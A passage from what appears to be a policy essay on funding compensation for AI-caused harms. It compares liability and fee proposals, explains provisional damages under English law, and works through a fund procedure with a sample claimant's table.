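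Trout has four objections to Weil's plan: it may be unconstitutional, small harms linked to catastrophic risks may be hard to find, courts' estimates would be erratic, and companies might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research. Fees avoid most of these problems and don't depend on a near miss happening first. Against taxes on risk, Weil argues that nobody can yet tell how dangerous a system is before its release, whereas a failure provides some evidence. Trout's experts would be guessing, but juries under Weil's plan would also have to estimate the risk, after hearing from rival experts.

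If a developer has already paid an accurate fee for an $8 billion risk, it should not also pay punitive damages for that risk after a near miss. It would still owe the patient her $100,000. Trout would spend the fees on safety research by adding public money to projects that developers choose to support, so exposed people would get no cash. If a developer's project received this money, the developer could not fairly count it as its own contribution to a windfall fund.

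### Claims that stay open

Courts in England and Wales can compensate someone for an injury now without guessing about a later one. Section 32A of the Senior Courts Act 1981 lets them award provisional damages when there is a chance that the claimant will later develop a serious disease or get seriously worse. The court calculates the award as if that won't happen, and the claimant can return for more if it does. In *Power v Bernard Hastie & Co Ltd & ors* (WTLR, 2022), a man exposed to asbestos had obtained an order in 1993 that let him return, with no time limit, if he developed certain conditions. Such an order would have helped the son in the Ohio case, whose father's early payment from an asbestos trust ended any claim for the cancer that killed the father.

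The later harm has to be distinct from the one already paid for. Guildhall Chambers' *Provisional Damages and the Need for a ‘Clear-Cut Event’* (2026) discusses a 25-year-old woman whose hip condition had gone undiagnosed for three years after her birth, and who faced various possible operations over the rest of her life. When an injury gets worse gradually, it is hard to say where the part already paid for ends. Among AI harms, a second theft from a bank account is easy to separate from the first. But a translator who loses a few clients each year has one continuing loss, and the fund would do better to review her income periodically.

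### A procedure for the fund

An administrator could use these tools in the following order:

1. List each loss by what happened and when, and name the harm in every claim for a risk.
2. Reject advance payment for any risk whose victims the fund will repay in full.
3. Work out what share of each loss the fund can afford, then subtract money already received for that loss.
4. Assess need last, treating the repayments as money the person now has.
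5. Leave the file open for distinct later harms.

Suppose the laid-off woman was out of work for ten months at $3,000 a month and received $9,000 in unemployment benefits. A scammer also stole $12,000 from her, and her bank refunded $5,000. Before adopting the second step, the fund had sent everyone $10 for the risk of fraud. The table shows what the fund would owe her if it could pay every claim in full.

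| Her claim | Amount claimed | Adjustment | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost wages | $30,000 | $9,000 in benefits | $21,000 |
| Stolen savings | $12,000 | $5,000 refund and $10 for the risk | $6,990 |
| Unpaid rent | $5,000 | she can pay it from the restored wages | $0 |
| Chance that the scammer will borrow in her name | $500 | hasn't happened, so the file stays open | $0 |
| 1 percent risk of death in a catastrophe | $10,000 | none | $10,000 |
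| Total | $57,500 | | $37,990 |

The last claim doesn't overlap with the others, so it stays on the list if the fund accepts claims for exposure. If the fund pays an equal dividend instead, she gets $27,990 for her losses and the same dividend as everyone else. If the fund can cover only half of each loss, she gets $6,000 for the wages and $990 for the savings.

Two years later, the scammer uses her stolen details to borrow $8,000. She can then reopen her file and claim the $8,000, and the fund subtracts nothing for the savings it has already repaid.
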